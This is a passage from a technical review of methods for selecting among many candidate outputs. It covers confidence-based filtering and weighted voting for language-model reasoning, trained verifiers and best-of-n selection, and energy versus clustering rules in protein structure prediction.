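| last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

Almost all of the gain comes from discarding nine tenths of the chains, not from weighting. Local confidence is only slightly better than average confidence over the whole chain for choosing which chains to discard.

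Suppose 240 chains give the correct answer and 260 give the same wrong one. Weighting votes by confidence changes the result only if the correct chains are on average more than about 8% more confident, and filtering changes it only if they are more than about 8% more likely to be kept. If the filter keeps 93% of the correct chains and 87% of the wrong ones, the correct chains are only 7% more likely to be kept, and the wrong answer still wins. If it keeps 13% and 7%, the gap is still six percentage points, but the correct chains are nearly twice as likely to be kept, and the correct answer wins easily.

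Strong filtering can also lower accuracy. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, keeping the 10% of chains with the most confident endings lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%, though it raised that of one 8-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 83.9%. Filtering by confidence over the whole chain instead lowered GPT-OSS-120B to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to questions on which the model is confident in a wrong answer. When chains were scored by their least confident window, keeping the top 10% helped in 12 of 20 mathematics settings and hurt in the other eight.

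The test sets are also very small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the paper's headline gain on it, from 97.0% to 99.9%, is less than one problem. Repeating the draw 64 times makes the figures precise for these problems, but not for new ones.

### Stopping weak chains early

Confidence can also save computation. DeepConf first finishes 16 chains and uses them to set a confidence cutoff, then abandons any later chain as soon as its confidence over a window of tokens falls below that cutoff. It also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens with this method than with the full vote, and its accuracy was 97.9% compared with 97.1%.

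Much of the saving doesn't depend on confidence, as results for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 show. A full vote with 512 chains took 200 million tokens.

| Cutoff | Abandoning weak chains | Also stopping at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| lenient (top 90%) | 194 million | 88 million |
| strict (top 10%) | 140 million | 66 million |

With the lenient cutoff, almost all of the saving comes from stopping when the answers agree, which a plain majority vote could also do. The strict cutoff saves 30% by itself.

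### Later tests of confidence voting

Several 2026 papers support this division between weighting and filtering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) has the most thorough test of weighted votes, covering seven kinds of weight, eight open model settings and five sets of mathematics and science questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, five passed the usual threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. The experiment used only eight candidates per question, so it is weak evidence about large pools, and it didn't test filtering.

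*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 chains per question. DeepConf-style rules hardly changed the majority answer there either, except when they kept only the top 10%, which leaves about 13 voters, compared with 51 in the original experiments. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) tested a vote that uses how confidence changes along the chain. This vote beat the plain vote by 5.4%. It also beat two versions of DeepConf, by 4.8% when DeepConf weighted votes by average confidence and by 1.7% when it used the top 10% of endings. These figures imply that weighting gained only about 0.6% over the plain vote, while filtering gained nearly 4%.

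The right amount of filtering is hard to know in advance. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried every cutoff on 256 answers per question from Qwen3-8B. Finding the best cutoff required the answer key, and the share of answers it kept was 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% or 96%, depending on the test set.

DeepConf also gained little outside mathematics. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a model attempted tasks on websites, and the candidates were possible next actions. With the best version of DeepConf, the model completed 43.8% of the tasks in one test, compared with 43.2% with majority voting. DeepConf also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

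### Four rules on the same 32 answers

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) compares likelihood, chain length and voting on the same candidates. It also tests an *inverse model*, which is trained to reconstruct a chain of reasoning from the question and the answer. A candidate's score is the average log-probability per token that the inverse model assigns to the candidate's chain, given the question and the proposed answer. A chain that makes sense given its answer should score well.

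Training used chains from the original model that Korman had marked right or wrong. The inverse model learned to reproduce the correct chains, with an additional penalty of

max(0, 1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋))

where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities it gives to correct and wrong chains for the same question. The penalty is zero only when the correct chains lead by at least 1. Without it, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer. Because of these labels, the inverse model belongs with trained verifiers, while the other rules need no labels.

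The original model was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, trained with reinforcement learning on each task. In Countdown, the task is to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each rule chose a correct answer from 32 candidates. It includes only questions with both right and wrong candidates, since all rules do equally well on the others.

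| Rule | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| random candidate | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| highest log-probability | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| shortest chain | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| majority voting | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| inverse model | 96.9 | 76.5 |

Choosing the answer by the model's log-probability does as well as majority voting on Countdown, but no better than a random choice on GSM8K. Choosing the shortest chain does surprisingly well on Countdown, probably because the model stops when it finds a solution and keeps trying when it doesn't. This helps less on GSM8K, where a short chain may have skipped a step.

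Korman also split the questions by whether the correct candidates were in the minority.

| Questions | Number | Random candidate | Majority voting | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 19.6 | 38.8 | 92.9 |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 81.6 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 84.8 | 99.7 | 92.7 |

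The Countdown result contradicts the paper's explanation that voting can do no better than chance when correct candidates are in the minority. The wrong answers on Countdown evidently differed from one another often enough for a correct minority to win the vote. On GSM8K, the wrong answers must have matched more often.

On GSM8K, the inverse model solves about 27 more minority questions than the vote, but about 23 fewer majority questions. The net gain is five questions out of 472 after rounding, which could easily be chance. On Countdown, the inverse model solves about 750 more minority questions than the vote and loses nothing on the rest. But Countdown, like Sudoku, needs no learned score, because a short program can check the answers.

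### Wrong answers that repeat

To measure how often wrong answers repeat, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number that give answer a. If four of six wrong answers are "12" and the other two differ from it and from each other, C is 12/30, or 0.4.

Qwen3 can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one. C also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that the model often got wrong in both modes, so the increase wasn't just because reasoning leaves only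 the harder questions unsolved.

Reasoning also makes mistakes rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the candidates were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting among eight candidates recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

A model's confidence often can't reveal a mistake it makes repeatedly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of a set of graduate-level science questions for one small model and 66% for another. Candidate answers that disagreed with the majority had the same level of confidence as those that agreed. Their chosen tokens led the next most probable token by a median of 20.5 in natural-log probability, a factor of about 800 million.

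Agreement can also come from the way a question is presented. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, studied models that output a probability for each option in a list instead of writing an answer. Twelve such models gave the same answer to eight identical requests on 92% to 100% of questions. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models switched to a wrong answer at least once on 23% to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly. For the commercial model Jev, voting across the shuffled versions helped only modestly, and even unanimous answers were often wrong.

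### Sure of the wrong chain

The steps after an early mistake in a chain can follow naturally from it. Kang and colleagues give an example in which the model factors a quadratic equation incorrectly and then makes no further errors. The later steps have about as high a likelihood as those of a correct solution, because each is a sensible continuation of what came before, but their self-certainty is lower in this example. Korman's result on GSM8K shows that this problem can affect a whole test set, since choosing the most probable chain was no better than choosing at random.

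The final answer's probability can be even more misleading. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the answer's log-probability. For Qwen3-8B, this signal had a weight of +0.13 without reasoning and −0.18 with it, so with reasoning on, a more confident answer counted as evidence *against* being correct. A likely reason is that the reasoning already determines the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how strongly the answer follows from that reasoning. However, the formula also includes agreement between candidates, so the log-probability might not have this negative relationship with correctness if used alone. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative both with and without reasoning.

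A score can also look better than it is because it identifies easy questions. Models tend to write more on hard problems, and Althoubi found that shorter output was a strong sign of correctness in open-ended mathematics. But the candidates all answer the same question, so its difficulty can't distinguish them. The first version of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* concluded that confidence doesn't track correctness, but the revised version withdraws this conclusion for comparisons across different questions.

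### After reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answers and training makes successful chains more likely. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, measured how this training affects voting. They trained four small models on 2,000 mathematics problems and compared the accuracy of votes among 160 candidates before and after training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five test sets and three training runs.

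| Model | Gain in single-run accuracy | Vote before training | Vote after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6 | 51.5 |

All four models became more accurate in single runs, but accuracy under voting rose only marginally for one and fell for the other three. The largest drop, for Qwen2.5-3B, is also the least certain, because results across its three training runs had a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

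During training, the models' errors became more correlated across runs, with the correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.46 for Llama. Runs on the same question are still independent, but the correlation rises because the chance of a correct answer moves towards 0 on some questions and 1 on others. A vote can't help on a question that the model nearly always gets wrong in the same way. Llama's vote reached 58.5% after 125 training steps and then fell to 51.5% by step 500, while its single-run accuracy rose overall. Training also lowered oracle accuracy on mathematics by 1.6 to 2.8 points for the three Qwen models, so even a perfect selection rule would have scored lower.

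Williams and colleagues avoided most of this damage by dividing the training problems among several copies of the model and pooling the copies' answers in one vote. With 16 copies, the vote was 1.2 to 5.5 points more accurate than with one fully trained model, for the same total training and the same number of candidates.

Worse calibration is a separate problem from more correlated errors, and the evidence for it is less direct. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which models trained to reason became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of longer reasoning.

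Calibration also differs between families of models. Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula to Google's Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a formula fitted to Olmo 3 itself. The transferred formulas usually still ranked answers well, but a confidence cutoff tuned on one model can accept far too many or too few answers from another.

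## Separately trained scorers and best-of-n selection

Choosing answers by a language model's own likelihood or confidence rarely beats a majority vote. A scorer trained on answers marked right or wrong has an advantage, because its training data include convincing chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer. On mathematics problems, such a scorer has worked best when combined with a majority vote.

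### An energy for whole chains of reasoning

In *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer called the Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM), a small transformer that reads a question together with a complete chain of reasoning. The model summarizes this text in an extra token at the start, and a final layer converts the summary into a single energy.

"Outcome" means the labels depend only on the final answer, so nobody has to mark individual steps. A chain that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

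For each question, training compares every correct chain with every wrong one. The loss is the average over all these pairs of

ln(1 + exp(E⁺ − E⁻))

where E⁺ is the energy of the correct chain and E⁻ that of the wrong one. IRED's contrastive loss has the same form, but its wrong examples are artificially corrupted copies, while EORM's are real mistakes by language models. Suppose a correct chain has an energy of 1 and two wrong chains have energies of 0 and 3. The two pairs contribute 1.31 and 0.13, so the loss is 0.72. Nearly all of it comes from the wrong chain with the lower energy, which is the one that would win the selection.

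EORM's loss depends only on energy differences between chains for the same question, so its energies, like most others, can't be compared between questions. A question whose chains are all right or all wrong adds nothing to the loss.

The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH. Five open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated the chains, 256 per problem. In testing, one of these models generated 256 candidates for each new problem, and EORM selected the one with the lowest energy.

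### Large gains, but no comparison with the vote

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Model left out" means that EORM's training data included no chains from the model that wrote the candidates.

| Model | GSM8K, no selection | GSM8K, model left out | GSM8K, full training | MATH, no selection | MATH, model left out | MATH, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 38.5 | 75.6 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 21.8 |
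| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 76.0 | 91.0 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 90.7 | 28.9 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The main results compare EORM with the unaided models and with models fine-tuned for mathematics, not with a majority vote on the same 256 candidates. Such a vote might have produced much of the same gain. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, voting among 64 candidates raised the MATH accuracy of a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 49% to 63%.

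The closest comparison is with TTRL, which trains a model further on its own majority answers. On four other mathematics test sets, with 64 candidates per question, EORM averaged 74.3% for Qwen2.5 and TTRL averaged 73.5%. For Llama 3, EORM averaged 49.9% and TTRL 46.5%.

EORM also depends heavily on training with the model's own mistakes. On those four test sets, it gained about 13 points for each of the two models with full training, but only about 3 points when the model was left out of training. With Llama 3 left out, it gained nothing on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues describe this result as a rise from 42.9% to 76.6%, but 42.9% is Mistral's score in their table. A scorer like this one probably needs retraining when a new model comes out, whereas voting does not.

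### Best-of-n against the vote

Montgomery and colleagues compared a trained scorer with majority voting on the same candidate answers. Their verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model whose output layer they replaced with a small network that produces a score. Its training loss is nearly the same as EORM's if the negative of the score is taken as the energy. The training set had 11,420 mathematics problems, each with right and wrong answers from ten models. The verifier is given only the final write-up of a solution. When the researchers also included the long reasoning before it, every selection rule that used the scores became less accurate.

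The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 candidates from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and the other sets contain math problems.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single run | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| best-of-n | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
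| weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| pessimistic rule | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-n is 3 to 6 points worse than majority voting on mathematics and about level with it on GPQA. Combining the same scores with the vote beats the vote alone.

### Two ways to combine a scorer with the vote

The weighted vote works like the score-weighted vote described earlier, with the verifier's scores as the weights. The pessimistic rule uses each answer's average score instead of its total, but subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers. For an answer a that n_a of the N candidates give, it computes

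mean score of a − α · ln N / (n_a + 1)

The rule uses only the average score when α = 0 and becomes a majority vote when α is very large. Montgomery and colleagues chose α = 0.5 using separate validation problems, and they note that a better verifier justifies a smaller penalty.

In this invented example with 32 candidates, the rules pick three different answers:

| Answer | Candidates | Highest score | Mean score | Total score | Mean minus penalty |
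|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 8.8 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Best-of-n picks 30 because of a single high score. The plain vote and the weighted vote pick 18, and the pessimistic rule picks 24.

The combined rules beat the vote in all eight comparisons, but the measured gains are small. A gain of 2.5 points on either AIME set is less than one problem. On the other two sets, which have 536 questions between them, the gains range from 0.5 to 2.1 points.

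In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues train a small model to rank a language model's answers using five features, including how often each answer occurs and how consistent the reasoning behind it is.

A scorer can improve on the vote only if its ratings contain information that the vote counts lack. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, prove a limit on this for candidates whose quality lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that additional evidence carries I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) about the candidates' quality, beyond the answer counts and whatever else is already known. Under a technical assumption, the expected quality of the chosen candidate can then rise by at most

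√(I/2)

compared with the best possible choice without the evidence. A gain of 10 percentage points, for example, needs at least 0.02 nats. A scorer whose ratings merely follow the vote counts adds nothing, even if it separates right from wrong answers very well.

### Which rule wins at which budget

Scoring with a small verifier takes almost no time, so combining its scores with majority voting takes barely longer than voting alone. On one GPU, generating 32 candidates for an AIME 2025 problem took 24 minutes, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds.

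The alternative is a *generative verifier*, which writes out its reasoning about each candidate before judging it. Montgomery and colleagues tested one called Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters and took 57 minutes to check the 32 candidates twice each. With a fixed budget, those 57 minutes must come out of the time for generating candidates.

With two checks per candidate, the small verifier's combined rules beat Heimdall at budgets below 22.5 minutes per problem. Measured in arithmetic operations, the threshold was 2.2 × 10^16, about the compute needed to generate 35 candidates. Heimdall did better at larger budgets, because extra candidates no longer helped much while more careful checking did.

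The paper's headline result is that the small verifier beats Heimdall by 15.3 points at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, Heimdall can check only one candidate in that time, so it has no alternatives to choose from, while the small verifier can choose among 16. With two more minutes, Heimdall can check four candidates, and the lead shrinks to 2.8 points.

### Over-optimisation

As n increases, a trained scorer is more likely to pick a rare wrong answer that it scores too highly, a problem called *over-optimisation*. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, reported this effect. The accuracy of its verifier's choices rose with the number of candidates at first and then fell, because large pools contained more wrong solutions that the verifier could score highly.

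Gao and colleagues (2022) studied the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for a high score from a smaller model, the large model's score rose, levelled off and could then fall.

Montgomery and colleagues ran a more recent test with up to 128 candidates per AIME problem. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n's accuracy soon levelled off and then declined, while the combined rules kept improving and stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of the vote. The researchers repeated the test with candidates from four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Best-of-n was slightly behind the vote with few candidates and far behind with many.

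The combined rules hold up better because a single overrated candidate can decide best-of-n but adds little to its answer's total. They can still fail if the verifier overrates many candidates with the same wrong answer.

The decline doesn't always appear at practical values of n. EORM's accuracy generally kept rising in tests with up to 256 candidates. Its training data consisted of chains from the same models that generated the candidates, so it may already have included most of those models' convincing mistakes.

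### Why more rating stops helping

A language model can also rate its own solutions without special training. Buvanesh and colleagues studied such ratings using the split described earlier, which divides r, the probability that a wrong candidate outscores a correct one, into a squared bias of r² and a variance of r(1 − r).

Suppose the ratings are normally distributed and a wrong candidate wins 30% of the time when each candidate is rated once. Averaging nine ratings per candidate lowers this to about 6%, which reduces both the variance and the squared bias. If the wrong candidate instead wins 60% of the time with single ratings, averaging raises this to 78%. The variance falls from 0.24 to 0.17, but the squared bias rises from 0.36 to 0.60. Over all pairs, bias falls at first, as averaging makes the model more consistent on pairs it tends to order correctly, and then levels off.

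In the experiments, doubling the number of ratings per candidate from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. By then, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error.

### Rating candidates in groups

Buvanesh and colleagues' method, SCORPIO, divides the candidates into random groups of four and has the model rate all four candidates in a group in a single request. It repeats this with new groups, averages each candidate's ratings and picks the candidate with the highest average. Ten rounds with 128 candidates take 320 requests, compared with 1,280 for rating each candidate separately ten times.

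One competition problem shows why scoring solutions in groups can reduce bias. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. Of 128 candidates, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, but 67 assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and gave 576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The model gave one of these wrong solutions a 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when rating it separately, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 attempts when rating it in random groups of four. In one of the groups, the model found the unjustified assumption after comparing the two answers.

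The researchers tested SCORPIO with two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. They compared it with separate ratings and with a tournament of pairwise comparisons, but not with majority voting. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better alternative's. On programming problems, all three methods were about equally accurate. Comparing programs in groups of eight increased the bias, possibly because comparing so many at once is harder.

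SCORPIO still fell short of oracle accuracy by 14.3 points on average. Larger models have a gap too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off about 9 points below the oracle when choosing among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks.

Using a different model as the judge helped more than additional ratings did. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's solutions raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. But GPT-OSS-20B is the stronger model, and it might have solved many of these problems by itself.

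### Selecting or solving

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running each verifier twice, once with the candidates and once without. It defines the *Selection Increment* as

accuracy when choosing among the candidates − accuracy when answering without them

The experiments use multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model looked at frames from the video and picked one of the answers. On the 1,837 questions in the Video-Holmes test, majority voting got 58.9%. An oracle, which picks the correct answer whenever it is among the eight, would have got 78.8%.

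| Verifier | Accuracy without candidates | Selection Increment | Compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7% | +28.7 | level |
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | +19.3 | 7.1 points worse |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | +17.6 | worse |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | +10.9 | worse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | 3.1 points better |

The verifiers that do worst on their own gain the most from the candidates, so a large Selection Increment doesn't mean that a verifier is worth using. Phi-3.5-V gains 19.3 points, but a simple vote would have done better and used less compute.

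The Qwen verifier is the same model that wrote the candidates. Its accuracy was 55.6% per run when it reasoned step by step, but half that when it acted as a verifier without candidates and answered directly from fewer frames. Its Selection Increment therefore largely reflects the fewer frames and the lack of step-by-step reasoning in the run without candidates.

A second table shows the results for Muse Spark 1.1, a strong model from Meta, on three other video tests.

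| Test | Majority voting | Muse choosing | Difference | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2% | 87.2% | +7.9 | −1.1 |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2% | 74.0% | +0.8 | +5.7 |
| VRBench | 91.0% | 87.8% | −3.3 | +3.7 |

On TempCompass, Muse was almost eight points more accurate than the vote, but it did slightly better still without the candidates. The gain therefore came from using a better model, and generating the candidates only added computation. On VRBench, Muse was more accurate with the candidates than without them, but the vote was already so accurate that using Muse made the result worse. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored below the vote there, by 1.6 points. The difference on MLVU-Test is too small to be statistically significant.

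The gap between the majority vote and the oracle didn't predict where a verifier would help. It was about 11 points on TempCompass, where both strong verifiers clearly beat the vote, and about 14 points on MLVU-Test, where neither clearly did.

A verifier can also answer with an option that none of the candidates chose. If that option is correct, the usual scoring counts it as a successful selection, although the verifier has solved the question itself. The weaker verifiers did this on up to about 13% of questions. When the researchers counted only choices from the candidates and corrected for the number of tests, their best margin over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant.

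## Protein structure prediction: lowest energy, largest cluster or highest confidence

Researchers who predict protein structures have compared scoring with voting since the 1990s. Their candidates are three-dimensional structures, and laboratory experiments show which is closest to the protein's actual structure.

### Predicted structures and their errors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues*, that folds into a characteristic shape, its *native* structure. A predicted structure is a list of coordinates for the atoms in the chain. To measure its error, researchers lay it over the experimental structure as closely as possible and compute the root-mean-square deviation,

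RMSD = √( (1/N) · Σ d_i² )

where N is the number of residues and d_i is the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue i. The unit is the ångström (Å), a tenth of a nanometre.

Many newer measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, because a few badly placed residues can dominate the RMSD. *TM-score* compares overall shape, *LDDT* compares local distances, and *DockQ* compares the interface where two proteins touch. A DockQ of 0.23 is usually the minimum for an acceptable interface.

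The main test of prediction methods is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released, and independent assessors grade the predictions (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*).

### Lowest energy against largest cluster

Early folding programs produced thousands of candidate shapes, computed each one's energy and returned the one with the lowest. In *Clustering of low-energy conformations near the native structures of small proteins*, Shortle, Simons and Baker (1998) compared this rule with choosing the centre of the largest cluster, which they defined as the shape with the most other shapes within 4 Å RMSD of it.

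Shortle and colleagues used 12 sets of candidates for ten small proteins. Eight sets came from a program that kept the helices and strands of the native structure and tried every allowed combination of angles between them. From 200,000 shapes per protein, they kept the 1,000 with the lowest energy. For the other four sets, a program assembled shapes from fragments of unrelated proteins, using only the amino acid sequence, and they kept the best 500. The statistical energy function favoured arrangements common in known proteins, especially water-repelling residues buried inside.

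The table gives each shape's RMSD from the native structure in Å. The last four rows are the sets assembled from fragments.

| Protein | Lowest energy | Cluster centre | Average candidate | Share of candidates in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cro repressor | 5.6 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 4% |
| ribosomal protein fragment | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 7% |
| 434 repressor | 5.2 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 5% |
| calbindin | 4.7 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 5% |
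| scorpion neurotoxin | 2.1 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 2% |
| trypsin inhibitor | 10.0 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 2% |
| ubiquitin | 5.3 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 5% |
| iron-sulfur protein | 8.4 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 4% |
| protein A | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 82% |
| homeodomain repressor | 5.2 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 42% |
| cro repressor | 7.9 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 3% |
| calbindin | 5.8 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 9% |

The cluster centre was closer to the native structure than the lowest-energy structure in nine of the 12 sets, with an average error of 3.8 Å compared with 5.5 Å. The sample is small, and if the two rules were equally good, the cluster centre would still be closer in at least nine sets about 7% of the time. On the four more realistic sets, each rule was better twice. Clustering did much worse than lowest energy only on the scorpion neurotoxin, a very irregular protein held together by four chemical cross-links.

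### Why a cluster centre is a majority vote

No two of these shapes are exactly alike, so in a plain vote each candidate would get one vote. Clustering counts neighbouring shapes as the same answer, which makes it a coarse version of the similarity rule that Eikema and Aziz applied to translations. Even a small cluster can win. For the trypsin inhibitor, the largest cluster held only 2% of the candidates, but the shape chosen from it was 7.5 Å closer to the true structure than the lowest-energy shape.

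Energy still mattered, because Shortle and colleagues used it to cut the candidates from 200,000 to 1,000 before the vote. When they kept the 1,000 most compact shapes instead, the cluster centres for five of the eight proteins were no closer to the native structure than an average candidate. Their method was a strict filter followed by a vote, as in the most successful versions of DeepConf.

Shortle and colleagues offer a physical explanation, in which the native structure lies in a deep, narrow well in the middle of a broad, shallow basin. The narrow well depends on exact hydrogen bonds and contacts between atoms, which their energy function was too crude to capture. The basin is broad because helices and strands can shift a little without exposing the water-repelling residues, and even a crude energy function can detect this. They also compare clustering to averaging out noise in the energy.

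A broad basin also has a physical advantage. At temperature T, measured in units of energy, the probability of finding a protein in a basin is proportional to the sum of exp(−E/T) over the basin's shapes, which is the same total that the score-weighted vote gives an answer. Suppose one basin has a single shape with energy 0 and another has 50 shapes, each with energy 3. At T = 1, their totals are 1 and about 2.5, so the protein spends more time in the broader basin even though its shapes have higher energies.

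### How AlphaFold ranks its own samples

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which transformed the field at CASP14 in 2020, is a neural network that predicts the structure directly and also estimates its own errors. For each pair of residues, it estimates the error e_ij that residue j would have if the predicted and true structures were lined up at residue i. These estimates give a predicted TM-score:

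pTM = max_i (1/N) · Σ_j E[ 1 / (1 + (e_ij/d₀)²) ]

E[ ] is the average over the network's predicted distribution of errors. The distance d₀ depends on the protein's length and is about 6.4 Å for 300 residues. At that length, an error of 2 Å contributes 0.91 and an error of 20 Å contributes 0.09. A related score, *ipTM*, covers only pairs of residues in different chains, so it estimates how well the chains fit together. AlphaFold 2 ranks its candidates for a complex of several chains by 0.8 · ipTM + 0.2 · pTM.

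*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, so different random seeds give different candidates. In the standard setting, AlphaFold 3 makes five structures from each of five seeds and returns the one with the highest confidence score. This score is trained by comparing complete structures that the network generates during training with the true ones. In this respect it resembles TRM's halting score more than AKOrN's energy.

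For antibodies bound to their targets, Abramson and colleagues found in 2024 that the top-ranked structure kept improving up to 1,000 seeds, or 5,000 candidates. Evidently, wrong structures with high confidence didn't displace better ones at the top of the ranking as the pool grew. Extra samples from the same seed made little difference, and other kinds of molecules generally showed no such large gain.

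They also report that confidence tracks accuracy, but only from one complex to another, since this analysis includes just the top-ranked prediction for each.

### Confidence as a learned energy

AlphaFold normally relies on an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. Residues that touch tend to mutate together, so the alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function and needs the alignment mainly to find the right region of it. They use "energy" to mean a function that reflects how likely a shape is and is best near the native structure, rather than a physical energy.

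To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold a candidate shape as a *template*, an input normally used for the known structure of a related protein. They hid the template's amino acid sequence and most side-chain atoms, because AlphaFold was overconfident when the template's sequence closely matched the protein's. They then scored the candidate by multiplying three numbers:

- AlphaFold's average confidence in the positions of the residues
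- its predicted TM-score
- the TM-score between the candidate and AlphaFold's output

The last number is similar to a residual, since it shows how little the network changed the shape it received.

The table shows results for 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures. DeepAccNet is a neural network trained to estimate how accurate a structure is, and Rosetta is a folding program with a hand-designed energy function.

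| Score | Rank correlation with true quality | TM-score of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy | 0.760 | 0.901 |

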